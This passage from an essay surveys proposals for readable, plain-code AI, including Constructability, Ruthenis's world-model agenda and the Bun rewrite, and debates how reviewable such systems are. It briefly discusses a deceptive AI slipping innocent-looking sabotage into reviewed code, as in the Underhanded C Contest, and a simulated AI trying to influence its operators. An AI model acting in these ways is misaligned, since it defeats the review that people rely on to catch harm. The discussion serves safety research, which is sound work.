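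The reply that Wentworth took most seriously is that a probability model gets its answers from a known procedure, which combines the evidence from all the links in the diagram, while a neural network can learn almost any procedure. If researchers discovered that a network was performing this kind of inference on some gigantic diagram, they would consider it major progress, even if they couldn't read the diagram. Anyone who builds a probability model already has this knowledge, and there are fewer places where a dangerous calculation could go unnoticed. Wentworth said he at least partly accepted this argument.

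### A trillion parts or a quadrillion

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks both sides should pay more attention to size. If a neural network needs 5,000 unlabeled numbers for a task and a probability model needs only 5, the probability model is obviously easier to understand. But if the network needs a quadrillion and the model needs a trillion, nobody can understand either. Reading the smaller system at one part per second would take more than 31,000 years. Byrnes expects a general AI to be roughly this large however developers build it, because the world it has to know about is complicated.

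He makes the same point about code. He compares two hypothetical programs for recognizing images, one a network with 100 million learned numbers and the other 5 million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. He considers the Python version only slightly easier to understand.

Byrnes's opponent in that discussion thought Byrnes was underrating Python. People can prove things about a program made of discrete steps, and can use tools to rewrite it in a simpler form that does the same thing. For example, researchers found that a small network had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network used Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves, but in Python the same sum is `(9 + 5) % 12`. Byrnes answered that this line has no unlabeled parts and is therefore a poor guide to a program that can recognize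 tens of thousands of kinds of object. Rewriting cannot make such a program short if the objects have little in common.

Others pointed out that people have already built very large readable models, such as the engines that simulate physics in video games and programs that predict how an epidemic will spread. No one person understands the whole of such a program, but its developers collectively do. These programs contain useful names because people wrote the code. Byrnes doubts that anyone could name everything a general AI would learn, including the half-conscious hunches that a great physicist relies on.

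He also asks whether a readable AI's code would contain facts such as "tires are usually black". If so, people would have to write in a vast number of them, as Cycorp did for Cyc. Otherwise, the code would have to be a procedure for learning such facts. That procedure might be short and clear, but the procedure for training a language model is too, and people still don't consider language models readable.

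Some researchers hope for a design with separate parts for knowledge, planning and goals, so that an auditor could read the goal even if the knowledge remained unreadable. But a goal such as "advise people without manipulating them" has to refer to something in the system's knowledge, and somebody has to find out which of its unlabeled concepts, if any, corresponds to manipulation. Byrnes thinks that knowing the format in which the system stores its knowledge would be almost no help with this.

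### AI that grows by reviewed changes

Segerie and Gédéon (2024), in *Constructability*, propose that developers write AI systems as plain code and have language models do most of the writing. A powerful model, confined to a laboratory, would improve the new system in small steps. It would submit each step as a pull request, a proposed change that people and other language models would review. Automatic tests would check each module separately. Only the finished code would leave the laboratory, and it would not keep learning.

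Proponents expect reviewers to find backdoors, attempts to gain power, and unintended goals. For example, if a system meant to capture cobras began to breed them, this would be visible in its code. If a program that scores job applications marked down words associated with women, reviewers could delete that rule without retraining anything. The history of changes would also show when and why each rule was added.

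Their best evidence that plain code can be powerful is the chess program Stockfish as it was before it began to use a neural network in 2020. Between its first version and its tenth, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, the first version would be expected to score about one point in ninety games against the tenth. However, nobody could predict Stockfish's moves by reading those 14,000 lines. Chess also has few rules, whereas XCON's programmers had to keep adding rules to the system because DEC kept adding products. A household robot would meet even more special cases.

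Segerie and Gédéon also ran a small experiment on pictures of flowers, mostly daisies. They divided the flower into a head, a leaf and a stem, and divided the head into petals and a disk. A tiny neural network learned to recognize each part, and other tiny networks combined the results. The

 whole system classified 76% of the pictures correctly in a set where half showed the flower. A single ordinary network with fewer than 1,000 parameters got 92% right, so the divided system made three times as many mistakes.

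The division made the parts somewhat independent. Replacing the petal network with another, trained on slightly different data, caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. An auditor could therefore check or repair one part without retraining the others. But the parts are still neural networks, and a person had to sort the training pictures of petals and stems by hand because language models were too unreliable at it.

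They estimate how much code a general system might need by imagining a person who learns one new concept every minute for 20 years, or about 10 million concepts. At ten lines per concept, the program would have 100 million lines, about as many as the macOS operating system. One person reading a line per second for 40 hours a week would need over 13 years to read it, but a hundred people could do it in seven weeks. As with Cyc, the readers would know what each line means without knowing everything that follows from the lines together.

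A harder problem is that the AI writing the code might be hostile. Segerie and Gédéon assume for now that they can neglect the possibility of a deeply deceptive AI, and they admit that their case for safety is weaker than their case for feasibility. A reader of the proposal mentioned the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious. A good entry looks at worst like an honest mistake, so reviewers would have to find every bug to stop all such sabotage. The same reader suggested strictly limiting the kinds of code the AI may write, as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory does for C programs. Restricted languages such as Cedar use this approach.

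### A description of the world without an agent

Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, hopes to produce a readable world model rather than a readable agent. The model would describe how things work and have no goals of its own. People would use it to find, for example, a way to enhance human intelligence or make AI safe. He compares reading it to understanding "a vast complex codebase" while learning new physics from a textbook. Readers would look up what they needed and could check that the model was safe before running it.

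Ruthenis proposes compressing a huge amount of data by having a program search for its shortest possible description in a language like Python. The description would save space by defining each common pattern once and then referring to the definition. Using a neural network would waste space, because the description would have to list every number in the network. He therefore expects the shortest description to introduce its concepts through a long chain of definitions, each simple to someone who knows the earlier ones. A reader could start anywhere, follow the definitions back to ordinary Python, and then work forward again.

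Ruthenis wants only the result of the search to be symbolic, so the search doesn't have to be readable. He thinks earlier symbolic systems failed because they learned by moving from one symbolic structure to another, which is a very inefficient way to search. Similarly, mathematicians need only the Lean proof, not the network that found it. But Lean's kernel can check a proof that no one understands, and there is no such kernel for descriptions of the world.

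The plan is far from complete. Ruthenis considers part of the theory well developed, but has only preliminary ideas about how to divide raw data into samples from which a program could learn the right concepts. Working systems are much less ambitious. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) write in *One Life to Learn* that earlier research on learning world models as programs focused on simple environments with plenty of data and no randomness. Their own work adds randomness and removes human guidance.

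A mathematical objection comes from a theorem the AI researcher Shane Legg proved in 2006. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a second program can run a copy of it and always output the opposite of its prediction. The predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong, although the second program is only a few lines longer than the predictor. So a predictor that can eventually learn to predict every sequence a million-line program can produce must be about a million lines long.

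Ruthenis replies that something long can still be readable. No one can keep all of Wikipedia in mind, but people can use it by finding the article they want and ignoring the rest. This answers the theorem well, since the theorem limits only a program's length, but it is a weaker account of how a world model would behave. One Wikipedia article doesn't change what another means, whereas a prediction about a new drug might depend on thousands of definitions at once. A reader could look up each definition and still have to run the model to get the prediction.

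In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) draws a gloomier conclusion from Legg's theorem. He thinks people could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would change itself as it learned until "it looks like noise." One can shorten any description that still contains a pattern, so the shortest description contains none and looks random to a reader who doesn't already know how to decode it. This counts against Ruthenis's proposal, which relies on the shortest description being readable. Ruthenis does expect some trouble from "code-golfing", making a program as short as possible at the expense of clarity, but hopes that practical adjustments will fix this. Such adjustments might work if the search could accept a somewhat longer description in exchange for simpler definitions.

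Wyeth doubts that elegance makes an AI safe. He thinks safety depends on the system's goal, and that a complicated algorithm with the same goal may be about as safe. One reader objected that a well-understood design can rule out particular failures. For example, a system that can give only limited weight to tiny chances of enormous rewards can't be swindled by someone who promises it such a reward, and we can know this without predicting the system's decisions. But the reader agreed that ruling out one kind of failure doesn't prevent the others.

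A model that predicts the world well also has to predict people. One critic of Ruthenis fears that a sufficiently detailed simulated person, or a simulated AI, might suspect it was in a simulation and try to influence whoever was running it. Ruthenis calls this one of the main ways his plan could fail. He suggests leaving people out of the data and modeling only physics or biology, which might be enough to develop new medical treatments. The critic answers that people choose which observations to record, so nearly all data contains traces of them.

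In the online discussion *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, one participant says that nobody knows of a design combining neural networks with symbolic programs that is meaningfully safer than a neural network alone. This participant thinks it is a big mistake that so few safety researchers are looking for one. Another points out that anyone who found a safer design would also have to catch up with the leading companies or persuade them to adopt it.

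### Conventional algorithms written by AI

In *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, Rivelli (2025) accepts that advanced AI will probably consist of language models, and he doesn't ask for general intelligence to be readable. He wants the models to design conventional algorithms for controlling power plants or economies, not to control these systems themselves. People would test the algorithms, and elected bodies or even voters in a referendum would decide whether to use them.

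Rivelli requires the AI to write its code in modules that people can test separately, with comments that explain what each module does, why the AI designed it that way, and how it serves the whole system. Engineers should test the modules alone and together, prove the most critical ones correct where they can, and keep monitoring the program while it runs.

Rivelli prefers such programs mainly because they are deterministic, so the same input always leads to the same output. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, but one that always picked the most likely word would also be deterministic, and hardly any easier to predict. He acknowledges that in some cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a few simple rules, there is no known way to find out what will happen except to run the program.

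He suggests choosing algorithms that engineers have proved to be free of such behavior, and monitoring the rest. Such a proof would be hard to get for a sizable program, and it may also be unnecessary. Engineers can try to prove that a controller will never open two valves at once, even if they can't predict when it will open either of them. The comments are also less reassuring than they seem, because a comment is a kind of label, and the program runs the same way even if later changes make the comment false, as happened at Balancer.

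### Half a million lines in eleven days

By 2026, language models were writing programs on the scale that these proposals require. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and the rewrite took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team would have needed a year to do it by hand.

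If the new version was about as long as the old one, a person would have had to read a line per second for more than 13 hours a day to keep up with Claude's writing. The project relied on other checks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, mentions trial runs and "adversarial review", in which reviewers look for faults in the code. By July 19, Willison had found signs of the Rust version in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

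A port is easier to check than a new program, because someone can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the results. The plain-code AI that Segerie and Gédéon have in mind would have no old version to compare with, except perhaps a neural network whose behavior people didn't fully trust.

Sumner chose Rust because he was tired of worrying about crashes, many of which came from mistakes in how Bun managed memory. Rust's compiler rejects code with several common mistakes of this kind, unless the programmer marks a passage as exempt. Rust users therefore get a guarantee about every run of the unmarked code without reading it. The guarantee covers only those mistakes, so a program can pass the compiler's checks and still do the wrong thing.

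A company reverses only the code changes whose faults it notices, so a low reversal rate can hide serious faults. By that measure, Balancer's faulty rounding would have counted as a success for four years. It would still be encouraging if a company's developers started using AI and submitted twice as many pull requests, and the share later reversed stayed the same.

If the number of changes doubles but reviewers' hours stay the same, each change gets half as much of their time or has to wait. Segerie and Gédéon want language models to do much of the reviewing, which would keep up with any amount of code. But a reviewing model is usually a neural network, so people would be trusting an unreadable system to check another system's readable code. They could rely on the model less if it had to supply proofs that a small checker could verify, though someone would still have to decide what to prove.
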